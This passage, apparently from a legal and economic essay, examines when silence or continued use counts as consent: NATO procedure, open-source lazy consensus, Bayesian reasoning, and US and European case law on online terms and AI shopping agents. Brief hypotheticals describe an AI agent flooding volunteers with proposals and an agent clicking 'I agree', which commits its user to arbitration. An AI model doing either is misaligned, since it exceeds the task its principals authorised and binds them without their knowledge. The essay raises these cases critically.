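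By Simmons's standards, Greece probably did consent. As far as the Congressional Research Service's account goes, the consequences it faced were closer to a board member's nervousness than to losing an arm. Simmons also separates consent as an act, which creates obligations, from consent as an attitude of approval, which doesn't. So silence at NATO is good evidence that no government will stop a decision, and much weaker evidence that they all like it. That is enough for NATO, which only needs to know that nobody is using a veto, but not for someone who wants to learn what the members think.

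### Lazy consensus in open-source projects

Volunteers who write free software together use a similar method called lazy consensus. At the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many such projects, a contributor states a plan in a public email, usually waits 72 hours, and goes ahead if nobody objects. Apache Airavata's *Lazy Consensus* explains that 72 hours allows for different time zones and people's other commitments. Apache OpenOffice advises waiting longer if the period touches a weekend. Contributors who feel sure of the community's support can skip the announcement and start work.

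Objecting takes slightly more effort at Apache than at NATO, because Apache wants objectors to give a legitimate reason and be open to discussing alternatives. OpenOffice's guidance also says that everyone who cares about the project has to watch what is happening as it happens, because late objections cause upset. *Lazy consensus*, from MEDLab, a research lab that studies online communities, lists the method's drawbacks: it favours people with more free time, too few people may be checking, and nobody can be certain what silence means.

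Open-source projects can accept this because they can undo most mistakes. In its guidance on lazy consensus, Apache calls its version-control software, which keeps every earlier state of the code, a "time machine". *Lazy Consensus*, from the Eclipse Foundation, another open-source organisation, recommends the method for decisions that have little impact or are easy to revise, and tells contributors to state what the decision will be if no one objects.

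An AI coding agent could follow all of this exactly and still defeat the purpose. If it posted 200 proposals on a Friday night, each with a 72-hour deadline, the volunteers couldn't read them all in time, and their silence would mostly show that they were busy.

### How much a missing reply tells the sender

A sender often can't tell which recipients met Simmons's conditions, but it can estimate how much a missing reply should change its opinion. Suppose the supplier sends its price notice to 1,000 customers, of whom 800 are content with the rise and 200 object to it. Before any replies arrive, the chance that a particular customer agrees is 0.8. Suppose also that everyone reads the notice, that 90% of the contented customers don't bother to answer, and that only 10% of the objectors stay silent. (These figures are only for illustration.)

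Of the 800 customers who agree, 800 × 0.9 = 720 stay silent. Of the 200 who object, 200 × 0.1 = 20 stay silent. The chance that a silent customer agrees is therefore 720/740, or about 0.97. This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

Now suppose that 60% of the notices go unread, equally often in both groups. Nobody answers a notice they haven't read. Among the 800 customers who agree, 480 don't read the notice and 288 of the other 320 (90%) read it and stay silent, for a total of 768. Among the 200 who object, 120 don't read it and 8 of the other 80 read it and stay silent, for a total of 128. Of the supplier's 896 silent customers, 768 agree, a proportion of only about 0.86.

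When everyone read the notice, 180 customers objected, but only 72 did when most notices went unread. A manager at the supplier who counts complaints would think customers were more willing to accept the rise the second time, but their opinions were the same and fewer of them knew about it.

Silence is evidence of agreement to the extent that it is more likely from someone who agrees than from someone who objects. When everyone reads the notice, 90% of those who agree and 10% of those who object stay silent, a ratio of 9. When 60% of notices go unread, those figures rise to 96% and 64%, and the ratio falls to 1.5. Multiplying the starting odds of agreement, 4 to 1, by these ratios gives odds of 36 to 1 and 6 to 1, which correspond to the same probabilities of 0.97 and 0.86.

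Fear of objecting can weaken the evidence from silence as much as unread notices do. If everyone reads the notice but 60% of the objectors keep quiet because they worry about their next delivery, the ratio is 90 to 60, which is again 1.5, and the chance of agreement is again 0.86. Replies from people who agree also weaken the evidence. Some Apache contributors answer proposals they like with "+1", and if half of the contented customers sent similar replies, silence would raise the chance of agreement only to about 0.95.

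A reminder often adds little evidence of agreement, because software tends to fail the same way twice. If the same 60% of inboxes miss both notices, the second silence leaves the chance of agreement at about 0.86. If each notice instead had an independent 60% chance of going unread, two unanswered notices would raise it to 0.9.

### When acting on silence pays

Whether 0.86 is good enough depends on the stakes. Let q be the chance that the silent party agrees, B the benefit of going ahead if they do, and L the loss if they don't. Going ahead is worth qB − (1 − q)L on average. This is more than zero, the value of doing nothing, only if q is greater than L/(B + L).

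With B = $10 and L = $90, the threshold is 90/100 = 0.9. The supplier whose customers all read the notice is above it, at 0.97, and gains about $7.30 per silent customer on average. The supplier with the unread notices is below it, at 0.86, and loses about $4.30 per silent customer. With these values, acting on silence loses money on average once more than about 35% of notices go unread.

Even above the threshold, the supplier may do better to ask again than to go ahead. Suppose a phone call costs $1 and always gets a true answer. Even at 0.97, calling first is worth about $8.70 per customer, compared with $7.30 for going ahead on silence, because it avoids the few expensive mistakes. Going ahead on silence makes sense only if getting a real answer is slow, unreliable or more expensive than the mistakes it would prevent.

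The formula also explains why open-source projects can so readily treat silence as agreement. If undoing a mistake reduces the loss from $90 to $20, the threshold falls to 20/30, or about 0.67, and even the supplier with the unread notices could go ahead. NATO can't undo a war, so it relies on a high probability that silence means agreement. Its members talk first, so agreement is already likely when the silence period starts, and their delegations read what they receive.

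One reason not to treat the threshold as a test of consent is that whoever calculates it may not bear the loss. If the manufacturer would lose $90 but the supplier counts only the $5 it would spend on a refund and an apology, the supplier's threshold is 5/15, or one third. It would then go ahead even if six in ten silent customers objected.

A high probability of agreement also isn't agreement. If 95% of customers liked the new price, the calculation would favour charging it without sending a notice. Those customers would have the attitude of approval that Simmons sets aside, but they wouldn't have given the supplier any right to charge them more. The calculation can help decide whether silence is reliable evidence once the parties have some arrangement under which silence can count.

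### Katz on the cost of replying

The choice of rule also changes how people behave. The law professor Avery Katz analysed the rule on silence in *Transaction Costs and the Legal Mechanics of Exchange* (1993) and summarised his result in *When Should an Offer Stick?* (1996). Lawyers usually defend the ordinary rule, that silence is not acceptance, by saying that people have too many other reasons for not answering. Katz replies that this kind of argument becomes circular if people can adapt to the law, because their expectations will then follow whatever rule the courts choose. Lawmakers should therefore ask which expectations they want to encourage.

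Katz bases the case for treating silence as acceptance on the effort of replying. Under the ordinary rule, the people who want the deal have to reply, but if silence counts as acceptance, the people who don't want it have to reply instead. When 80% of 1,000 recipients want the deal, the ordinary rule requires 800 replies and the opposite rule only 200. When 5% want it, the ordinary rule requires 50 and the opposite rule 950. If every reply takes the same effort, counting silence as acceptance saves effort whenever more than half of the recipients want the deal.

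But a rule that requires people to reply in order to refuse also gives offerors a larger share of the gains from trade, as Katz notes. Suppose replying takes time that someone values at $2, and the goods are worth $10 to them. Under the ordinary rule they will pay at most $8, because they must reply to accept. If silence is acceptance, they will stay silent at prices up to $12, because at $12 they lose $2 whether they refuse or accept. A seller could even charge almost $2 for something worthless. Sellers would then have a reason to send far too many offers, including offers of things nobody wants.

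AI agents remove most of the saving from avoiding replies. If a reply costs a tenth of a cent, avoiding 600 of them saves 60 cents. Agents also remove most of the seller's power to profit from the trouble of refusing, at least when the customer has a working agent. People without agents would still have to refuse by hand, and they would probably get many more offers, because sending them would cost almost nothing.

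Even customers with good agents would lose money. Suppose a firm's agent receives 10,000 unwanted offers a month, each of which takes effect unless the firm objects, and the agent misses one in a thousand. Refusing the others costs about $10 in total. The ten it misses become contracts, and if each one costs the firm $90, the firm loses $900 and the seller makes money from the agent's errors.

Silence is also weaker evidence of agreement when replying is easy. The figure of 0.97 depended on contented customers not bothering to answer, but an agent can send a yes as easily as a no. If the manufacturer's agent normally sends both, a missing reply is mostly a sign that something has broken. Suppose that 2% of agents fail to reply when their principals agree, and 2% when they object. Silence then leaves the chance of agreement at 0.8, where it started.

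Human attention is still scarce, so a purchasing director may reasonably want routine reorders to go through without being asked about each one. She can give her agent standing authority to explicitly accept those reorders, so suppliers don't need to treat silence as acceptance.

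## Is a user bound by website terms that the agent never clicked to accept?

Many website owners post their terms and treat whatever a visitor does next as agreement. Suppose the packaging manufacturer's agent orders tape from an online shop it has never used before. Placing the order is an act that commits the manufacturer to paying the listed price. But the shop's terms, behind a link at the bottom of the page, also charge 20% for returns and require all disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The agent never clicked on anything that mentioned these terms. Does the manufacturer have to arbitrate?

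US lawyers sort online terms by what the user has to do to accept them. With clickwrap, the user ticks a box or clicks a button that exists only to accept the terms. Scrollwrap makes users scroll through the terms before they can click. With a sign-in wrap, a notice next to a button the user needs anyway, such as "Create account", says that pressing it also accepts the linked terms. Browsewrap requires no act beyond using the site. According to Hunton's *It's a Wrap*, courts routinely enforce clickwrap, usually enforce scrollwrap and consistently refuse to enforce browsewrap. Sign-in wraps fall in between, and courts judge them screen by screen.

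### Notice and an unambiguous act

The usual test appears in the Ninth Circuit's *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). Stephanie Hernandez and Erica Russell had used websites that offered free samples and gift cards in exchange for their contact details. They sued over unwanted marketing calls and texts, and the companies asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration. As evidence of agreement, the companies pointed to a sentence in tiny gray type near a large green "continue" button that began "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions".

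The court held that, unless a site owner can show that the user actually knew about the agreement, a contract forms only if the site gives reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and the user takes some action that unambiguously shows assent to them. Lawyers call this inquiry notice, because it depends on whether a reasonable user would have looked at the terms, even if this one didn't. The companies failed on both points. The type was barely legible, the link didn't look like a link, and the design drew attention to the rest of the page. Clicking "continue" did not by itself show assent. The owner has to tell users that the click will count as agreement, which the companies could have done in one extra sentence.

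Both requirements come from older cases. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to hold people to terms attached to software they had downloaded, because they had no reason to scroll down to where the terms appeared. *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), which *Berman* follows, held that putting a link close to the buttons a user must click isn't enough on its own to bind the user.

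The Ninth Circuit's *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025) comes closer to pure inaction. People paid JustAnswer $1 to $5 to ask an expert a question, which under its terms also enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. Three of them had seen a payment page where JustAnswer had already ticked an "I agree" box, so they only had to click "Connect now". The court found no agreement because nothing on the page explained which action would count as acceptance. It added that it might have decided differently if users had been asked to tick the box themselves. An AI agent that leaves a ticked box alone therefore probably hasn't accepted the terms, at least under California law.

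Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote that opinion, also wrote a concurrence arguing that his court's precedents on the second requirement are wrong. In his view, they come very close to requiring specific wording, whereas under ordinary contract law, agreement depends on what the other side could reasonably infer from someone's conduct. He preferred *Edmundson v. Klarna* (2023), in which the Second Circuit accepted an "I agree" notice that had no "by clicking" explanation. A click on the same page could therefore bind someone in a federal court in New York but not in San Francisco.

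### Similar screens, opposite results

Proskauer compares two 2026 federal appeals decisions that reached opposite results on notices just below a button. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks*, a divided Eleventh Circuit refused to hold a video subscriber to an arbitration clause. The link to the terms was in small gray text under two large red subscription buttons, among details about age limits and automatic renewal. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, the Sixth Circuit enforced an arbitration clause against a man who had clicked "Calculate" on a website that refers people to mortgage lenders. His screen was less cluttered, the link was blue, and someone who gives personal details to a lender-referral site should expect terms. The court still called conspicuousness a close question. It relied on his first and third visits because the page had a different format on the second.

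Proskauer points out that the decisions may be consistent, because the screens differed and the courts were applying state law in different settings. That is fair, but it doesn't help a shop owner much. In a 2025 dissent quoted in Goldman's *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases*, Judge Jay Bybee had warned that minor differences between websites would produce opposite results.

Even a single purchase can involve some notices that bind the customer and others that don't. In *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc.*, an unpublished Ninth Circuit decision of August 31, 2026, two customers had bought home alarm equipment online and signed up for a trial of a monitoring service. The notice on the purchase page was too faint. It was about half the size of the text on the "Place order" button and much harder to see than a warning about saved credit cards just above it. On the first two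 trial forms, the notice referred to "submitting this number" but the button was labelled "Next", so customers couldn't be sure which act would count as agreement. One customer later saw a third form, which both sides accepted had created an agreement, and the court sent his claims to arbitration.

An AI company lost on the same test that month. The plaintiff in *Skaggs v. X.ai* alleged that the chatbot Grok had disclosed private information, and X.ai tried to use its terms to move the case to Texas. Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, describes the two screens that a federal court in California rejected on August 13. The sign-up page showed several ways to register, then a line for people who already had accounts, and then the notice. The judge reasoned that a new user would stop reading at the line meant for existing users. On the chat page, the notice was at the bottom, beneath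 a large empty space. Its link was white and the surrounding words were light gray, which the judge didn't consider a contrast.

### The robot that knew the terms

A firm that knows a website's terms can be bound by them even if nobody clicked to accept them. The main authority is the Second Circuit's *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.* (2004), which concerned software that collected data from Register.com, a domain-name registrar. Register.com's contract with ICANN, which administers the domain name system, required it to give the public free access to its customers' contact details. Each reply to a query included a notice that, by submitting the query, the user had agreed not to use the data for mass marketing by email. Register.com later extended the restriction to marketing by post and telephone.

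Verio wrote a program that sent many queries every day to find people who had just registered a domain name. Verio then contacted them to sell its website services. After Register.com complained in writing, Verio stopped emailing them but kept sending letters and calling.

Verio argued that it had never agreed to the terms because the notice arrived only after it had sent a query and received the data. The court thought this argument might well have succeeded if Verio had sent only one query, or even a few sporadic ones. It compared Verio to a visitor at a fruit stand who bites into an apple and sees a sign asking for 50 cents only on the way out. He may owe nothing for that apple, but he can't return several times a day and keep eating for free because he sees the sign only when he leaves. Verio also objected that it had never clicked "I agree". The court replied that a person who takes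 an apple knowing the price owes the money whether or not they say they agree. It distinguished *Specht* because those users had visited once, and nothing proved that they had seen the terms.

The decision has some limits as a precedent. It upheld a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, so the court only had to find that the trial judge could reasonably expect Register.com to win. Judge Fred Parker, the third member of the panel, had drafted an opinion reaching the opposite result before he died. More importantly for AI agents, Verio admitted that it knew the terms. The court mentioned the notices that Verio's program had received, but because of the admission, it did not have to decide whether they would have bound Verio if nobody there had read one.

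### Giving notice to a machine

Courts judge notice by how the page looks. Under *Berman*, the test is whether a reasonably prudent internet user would have seen the text, and the judge in the Grok case compared white with light gray. A visual test still makes some sense for an agent that works from screenshots, since it receives roughly the picture a person would see. It makes much less sense for an agent that reads the page's underlying code, where a faint footnote and a red headline are both plain text. Such an agent could have picked up all the notices that failed in 2026. It could also pick up text that a designer had hidden from people.

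An agent can also miss a notice or link that a person would see. If it orders through a shop's programming interface, it may receive only the product and price and never load the page with a large, clear notice of the terms. Some pages load their footers only when the visitor scrolls down, so an agent that doesn't scroll may never receive a link to the terms there.

The existing test also assumes that users aren't experts. Judge M. Miller Baker, concurring in *Berman*, discusses *Long v. Provide Commerce* (2016), a California decision that favoured an explanatory sentence beside the link because the phrase "terms of use" may mean nothing to many people. A language model can explain the phrase, which raises the question of whether the law should expect more of someone who uses one.

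A user might be bound if what the agent reads counts as known to the user. Agency law usually treats what a human agent learns on the job as known to the principal, and a similar rule would stop firms from using software to stay ignorant of terms. Verio, for example, shouldn't have been able to escape the terms by making sure that only its robot saw the notice. But the rule works badly for browsewrap because, under *Register.com*, knowing the terms and taking the benefit is enough to be bound. An agent that compared tape prices at 40 shops and read every page in full could commit the manufacturer to 40 sets of terms, even if it bought from only one shop. A person comparing the same prices by hand would usually have accepted none of them. Shops would also have a reason to put their worst terms in hidden text, where agents would find them and people wouldn't.

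Receiving text is also different from knowing what it means. Browsers download parts of a page that the user never looks at. In *Specht* the users' browsers had presumably loaded the part of the page below the screen, and the court still found no notice. Unlike a browser, an agent can act on what it reads. But a log showing only that a return fee appeared somewhere in 30,000 words of page code is poor evidence that anyone took the fee into account. It would be much better evidence if the log showed that the agent had compared return fees and chosen this shop despite its 20% charge.

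Suppose instead that only notice to the human user counts. This rule fits the language of *Berman*, which is about what a consumer saw and did, and it protects people from hidden text. Users would still have to pay, because placing an order accepts the price, and ordinary sales law would cover returns and defects. Register.com would still have won, because its complaints reached people at Verio, a single persistent competitor. But a shop can't write to every customer who might send an agent.

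A stricter objection is that inquiry notice already binds people who never looked at the terms, as long as a reasonable user would have. If a shop's terms require arbitration and a clear notice of them appears beside the order button, a manual buyer who ignores the notice has to arbitrate. It is hard to justify exempting a buyer who didn't see the notice because they chose to send an agent. A reasonable user in this situation probably knows that shops have terms and sets up the agent to report unusual ones.

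The remaining proposal is to make shops offer their terms in a form that agents can reliably find and process. This would adapt both parts of the *Berman* test. A shop would put its terms in a standard place, mark them as an offer, and specify which message from the agent accepts them. The burden would fall on the shop, as it did in *Berman*, because site owners control the design of their sites. That reason applies equally well to software. The shop could also prove what the agent received by storing a copy of the terms file with the agent's acknowledgement. Proskauer advises businesses to keep dated screenshots and logs of what users did, but a screenshot doesn't prove what an agent reading the code received.

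Machine-readable terms don't solve everything. An agent can receive a file without having authority to accept the terms in it. A shop can also send 200 pages of terms because software will process them in seconds, but the user would still have to abide by what is on page 140. The terms shouldn't always have to be machine-readable, either. If a firm's managers have read them and keep sending the agent back for more data, as happened in Verio, the lack of a machine-readable file shouldn't excuse the firm.

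Machine-readable terms with an explicit acknowledgement seem the best of these options for a new customer, so long as the agent has authority to accept them. *Register.com* is a better guide when a firm returns every day, and the firm's logs may be evidence of what its staff knew or chose not to find out. None of the decisions about screens involved an AI agent visiting for someone else, so a court could still take a different approach.

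The manufacturer probably doesn't have to arbitrate over the tape. The link to the terms was at the bottom of the page, the agent never opened it, and nobody at the firm knew the terms. The shop's best argument is that courts have been most reluctant to enforce browsewrap against individual consumers, and the manufacturer is a business. But a human employee placing the same order would have had no better notice, and the shop shouldn't gain an arbitration clause just because the customer used an agent.

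### When the agent does click "I agree"

The answer changes if the shop has a tick box and the agent ticks it. The agent has then done what the shop asked for, and UETA § 14 allows an electronic agent to form a contract without human review. Not having seen the box is a weak defence for the user, because courts enforce clickwrap terms even though people routinely accept them without reading them. Someone who tells an agent to buy tape also has good reason to know that it will encounter tick boxes at checkout.

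But the usual argument for enforcing clickwrap doesn't fully apply when an agent clicks. In *Berman* the court explained that the consumer has received notice and has reason to know what the other side will infer from the click. A user whose agent clicks has at most a general expectation that some terms will appear. That expectation covers a return policy and perhaps an arbitration clause, but not a two-year purchase commitment behind a box labelled "I agree". For a term like that, the shop should have to show that the user had authorized the agent to accept it, or had led the shop to believe the agent was authorized.

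The task the user gave the agent also matters. If the manufacturer asked only for a list of prices, and the agent opened an account to see them, the manufacturer can argue that it never authorised a contract. The shop would answer that the click looked like any other customer's. The shop's argument is stronger when the agent doesn't identify itself, because the shop then has no reason to ask about the agent's instructions.

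Proskauer explains that in *Hoover v. Cleo AI* (2026), a federal court in Pennsylvania found that three users of Cleo AI's financial app hadn't accepted the company's terms by clicking "Continue" on a 2019 screen. But two of them had clicked "I agree" on a new screen in 2025, after the lawsuit began, and the court put their claims on hold for arbitration. The third user's case went ahead. If an agent had opened the app to check a balance and clicked "I agree" to get past the screen, it would have completed its task but also sent its user's lawsuit to arbitration. An agent should probably stop and ask before accepting terms that affect an existing dispute, and its developer shouldn't build it to click through every pop-up.

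Terms can be unenforceable even when a user clicks to accept them. In *Trimble v. Entrata* (2026), which Goldman also discusses, tenants had ticked a box to pay their rent online, but the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce the arbitration clause because the company could change the terms at any time without telling anyone.

### Amazon v Perplexity

Some site owners would rather keep agents out than make contracts through them. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser, which has an optional Assistant that can shop inside a user's password-protected Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the Assistant didn't identify itself and that its activity couldn't be told apart from a human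 customer's. It sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute, which prohibit unauthorised access to computers.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Yona explains in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because the users had given permission but Amazon hadn't. The order never took effect because courts suspended it during the appeal (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

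The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4, in an opinion that Rijo (2026) describes in detail in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The federal statute punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They reasoned that the Assistant is a tool, so the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send instructions. The California claim failed for the same reason.

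On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. The court left the August ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), published on September 21, reports that Amazon then returned to the trial court with an amended complaint. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

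Under the August ruling, Amazon probably can't, for now, use these two statutes to keep out a toolmaker whose agent works the way the court understood Comet to work. The ruling isn't a final judgment, and Yona notes that the judges stressed how narrow it was. An agent that ran on its developer's servers and contacted Amazon from there would raise a different question. Comet might too, if Amazon proves the court had the facts wrong.

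The ruling doesn't decide whether anyone agreed to Amazon's terms. Rijo points out that Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service. But to enforce its rule about agents as a contract, Amazon would have to show that the user had accepted it. Under *Berman*, that would depend on the screen the user saw when opening the account. Many customers presumably opened their accounts before shopping agents existed, so Amazon might also have to show that they had accepted a later change. Enforcing the contract would also mean suing its own customers, which few shops want to do.

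Describing the Assistant as a tool could affect disputes about notice. If software is too much like a browser to "access" a website, it is harder to argue that the same software "knows" the website's terms. Perplexity compared its Assistant to Safari filling in a customer's address at checkout, while Amazon argued that the Assistant does far more than display pages. The judges didn't choose between these descriptions, and they were interpreting a hacking statute. A court deciding a contract case could accept that the user does the accessing and still hold the user responsible for terms that the agent had plainly processed.

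A ban on agents may weaken a shop's claim that an agent accepted its terms by visiting. Register.com offered its data to anyone who would follow its conditions, so Verio's queries could count as acceptance, but a shop that tells agents to stay out has made them no offer. A user who agreed to the ban when opening an account breaks that contract by sending an agent. If the user has no account and never saw the ban, the visit was still unwelcome, but it is hard to see what offer the agent accepted.

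## Does carrying on after a change of terms count as agreeing to it?

A company that changes its terms often emails existing customers that anyone who uses the service after a certain date accepts the new version. It rarely asks them all to click again. A customer who keeps using the service is acting, unlike a firm that leaves a price notice unanswered, but is only doing the same thing as before. In 2026 two panels of the Ninth Circuit, both applying California law, reached opposite results in cases of this kind. Neither opinion is binding precedent, and the later one doesn't mention the earlier.

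### An email in the spam folder

Tile sells small devices that people use to find lost keys and bags. In the Ninth Circuit's *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc.* (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that stalkers had used the devices to track them. Two plaintiffs, Melissa Broad and a woman suing as Jane Doe, had accepted earlier versions of Tile's terms. The trial judge had found the arbitration clause in those versions too unfair to enforce where it covered other people's use of Tile's products. Tile wanted a version from October 2023 to apply because, under that version, an arbitrator would decide even whether a claim belonged in arbitration.

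Tile had emailed the new terms to all its account holders, saying that anyone who kept using its apps on or after November 26, 2023 would be agreeing to them. Broad found the email in her spam folder in January 2024, when she went looking for it. Doe never knew that Tile had sent it. Broad later opened the app occasionally to check that it wasn't sharing her location, and Doe downloaded it in March 2024 to search for her alleged stalker's tracker.

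Applying the *Berman* test of clear notice and an unambiguous act, the court considered three factors on notice:

1. The context favoured Tile, because both women had given an email address when they registered and should have expected updates there while their accounts were active.
2. So did the design of the email, which had a clear subject line and a bold blue link to the terms.
3. The lack of any other notice weighed against Tile. It could have interrupted each user's next visit with a pop-up, and it should have known that some users don't watch their email closely.

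Two of the three factors favored inquiry notice, so the court found it, though it added that a mass email won't always be enough. It then held that a reasonable provider would take opening the app after such a notice as acceptance, regardless of what the two women privately thought.

Tile had promised in its earlier terms not to enforce material changes to the arbitration section "unless you expressly agree to them". The court decided that using the app was express agreement because Tile had said in its email that use would count as agreement. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because if a company can decide by email what "expressly" means, its promise doesn't protect users who miss the email.

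Eric Goldman's blog post *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email* criticises the court for turning inquiry notice into a count of factors, which Goldman didn't recall seeing before. He also objects that the judges ignored any amendment procedure in Tile's terms, and the many emails that never arrive because an address is dead or a server blocks them. A further problem with the second factor is that a bold blue link helps only people who open the email, which they may never do if it goes to spam.

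Some companies give more notice than Tile did. When HBO Max's owner changed the organisation that would handle its subscribers' arbitrations in December 2022, it sent emails and showed pop-ups in the app, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *HBO Max Users Privacy Claims Divided Between Arbitration Providers* (2025). Like Tile, it said that continued use would count as assent, but a subscriber who opened the app would have been more likely to know that.

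### Four unopened emails

The August case, the Ninth Circuit's *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc.* (2026), concerned an employee, Scott Rickes. In 2019 Thermo Fisher sent four emails about a new arbitration agreement to his work address and gave employees 45 days to opt out. When Rickes later sued for age discrimination, the company argued that he had accepted the agreement by continuing to work without opting out. Its records didn't show that he had opened any of the emails or clicked the link. He declared that he received a great deal of work email and had never seen the agreement before the lawsuit. The court held that he hadn't accepted it.

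The court relied on its own decision in *Norcia v. Samsung Telecommunications* (2017) for the rule that silence alone isn't assent. According to Justia's summary, a customer sued over the performance of his Galaxy S4, and Samsung invoked an arbitration clause in a warranty brochure inside the box. The customer hadn't signed the brochure or done anything else to show that he accepted the clause, and Samsung couldn't establish an exception to the rule. He presumably kept using the phone, but that doesn't show he agreed to the clause, since people use the phones they buy whether or not they agree with the brochure.

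Who saw the notice does not explain the 2026 cases, because Doe knew no more about Tile's email than Rickes knew about his employer's. Broad did eventually find hers, but the court disregarded this because Tile had not argued the point in time. The difference also can't be that Doe and Broad did something while Rickes stayed silent, since going to work is an act, just as opening an app is.

The parties' earlier agreements explain more. Broad and Doe had already accepted Tile's terms, including an arbitration clause, while Thermo Fisher had no evidence that Rickes had ever agreed to arbitrate. For that reason, the *Rickes* court did not follow an earlier case in which an employee had signed an arbitration clause and authorised later changes to it. But Tile's users had authorised material changes only with their express agreement, so their earlier acceptance helps Tile less than it seems to.

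How hard it is to refuse may matter too, although neither opinion relies on it. Most people can delete an app more easily than they can leave a job. That fits the result in *Rickes* but fits Doe's case poorly, because refusing would have meant giving up a way to find a tracker that she believed a stalker was using.

The distinction therefore holds only in part. *Rickes* seems the better guide for people who never saw the notice, because they would have behaved the same way if the company had sent nothing. The argument for Tile is that users could otherwise keep their old terms forever by not reading their email. That would be a serious worry if email were the only way to reach them, but the court named a better way.

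A company has even less basis for claiming that customers agreed to new terms if they had already left. Curran (2024) concludes this in *No Assent Without Affirmative Action* from two decisions about former subscribers. Telling former customers about new terms probably won't bind them without separate evidence that they agreed.

### Screens that block and emails that mislead

The financial app Cleo did roughly what the court thought Tile should have done. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania's order in *Hoover v. Cleo AI, Inc* (2026), in 2025 Cleo showed a series of screens to anyone who wanted to keep using the app but hadn't accepted the current terms. The full terms were on the screen, and a sentence above the "I agree" button mentioned the arbitration clause. Cleo's records gave the dates when the two users who sued had clicked the button. The clause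 covered "past, present, or future" disputes, so it applied to their pending lawsuit. They also had sixty days to opt out by email and didn't.

That unused opt-out was not needed to prove agreement, because the clicks had already proved it. Cleo has appealed the part of the ruling that lets the third user continue in court, according to Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026).

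An opt-out is much more troubling when failing to use it is the only evidence of agreement. The staffing company TEKsystems was already facing a class action over unpaid overtime when it emailed its recruiters a new arbitration agreement on December 19, 2023. Anyone still employed on January 1 would count as having accepted it. Recruiters could stay in the lawsuit if they returned a form by January 9. Of the 164 who received the form, 41 returned it.

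People who do nothing stay in a class action of this type, but TEKsystems's arbitration agreement excluded them unless they opted out of the agreement. Koh's opinion in *Avery v. TEKsystems, Inc.* (2026), which is binding precedent in the Ninth Circuit, holds that a court supervising a class action may refuse to enforce an arbitration agreement that a company obtained in this way. In its first email, the company asked for a signature that made no difference. In its second, it required a signature from anyone who wanted to refuse. One message gave the opt-out deadline as January 2023, which had passed eleven months earlier. The company had also told recruiters that class actions "tend to enrich only attorneys".

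TEKsystems argued that the number of opt-outs showed its emails had been fair. Judge Koh replied that the number of people who hadn't opted out could just as well suggest confusion. The number of opt-outs doesn't show how many of the other recruiters preferred arbitration and how many misunderstood the emails or were on holiday.

*Avery* doesn't make every opt-out invalid. The class action also relies on an opt-out, but a judge approves the opt-out notice, and the company trying to escape the lawsuit doesn't write it alone. In *Hoover*, the plaintiffs relied on the same rule about class actions and lost, partly because the cases they cited involved companies that had misled people or deliberately tried to get around a pending lawsuit.

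### When European banks change their fees

European banks long used clauses that treat customers as having agreed to a change if they don't object, which lawyers call deemed or tacit consent. Recent ECL's *Interpretations of PSD2 in C-287/19 DenizBank AG* (2020) describes a dispute about contactless cards in which an Austrian consumer organisation asked a Vienna court to stop DenizBank from using such clauses. The case went to the EU's highest court.

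The EU's payment services directive lets a bank and its customer agree that silence will count as consent to changed terms, provided the bank gives two months' notice of each change. In *DenizBank* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union found no limit in the directive on the type of term that a bank could change this way. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had wanted to require explicit consent for essential changes, as Hogan Lovells' *CJEU rules on scope of variation provisions under PSD2* explains. National courts may still review the terms for unfairness when the customer is a consumer, according to the passage quoted in SCL's *The Strange Case of Contactless Payments Under PSD2*.

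The judges described tacit consent as covering changes that don't amount to a new contract. Addleshaw Goddard's *Long awaited judgement DenizBank* points out that they left open what happens when a change is big enough to create a new contract.

On April 27, 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, reviewed Postbank's deemed-consent clauses for unfairness and struck them down. Nearly every German bank had similar clauses, so banks needed another way to show that customers had agreed to higher fees, and some relied on customers' continued use of their accounts.

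One cooperative bank asked its customers for explicit consent and then wrote to those who hadn't answered, saying that their next transfer, cash withdrawal or card payment would count as a yes. In November 2022 a court in Hanover ordered the bank to stop, according to PKF Fasselt's *Current accounts*. The Federal Court of Justice took the same view in November 2024 in a refund case against a savings bank, summarised in Bonheur and Kamprolf's *Bundesgerichtshof entscheidet über die Erstattung von Bankgebühren* (2024). The customer had kept using his account and paid the fees for more than three years without protest. The court held that using an account does not show whether the customer accepts a new fee, because people need an account to take part in economic and social life. It also found that the result was not unreasonably hard on the bank, which could terminate the contract.

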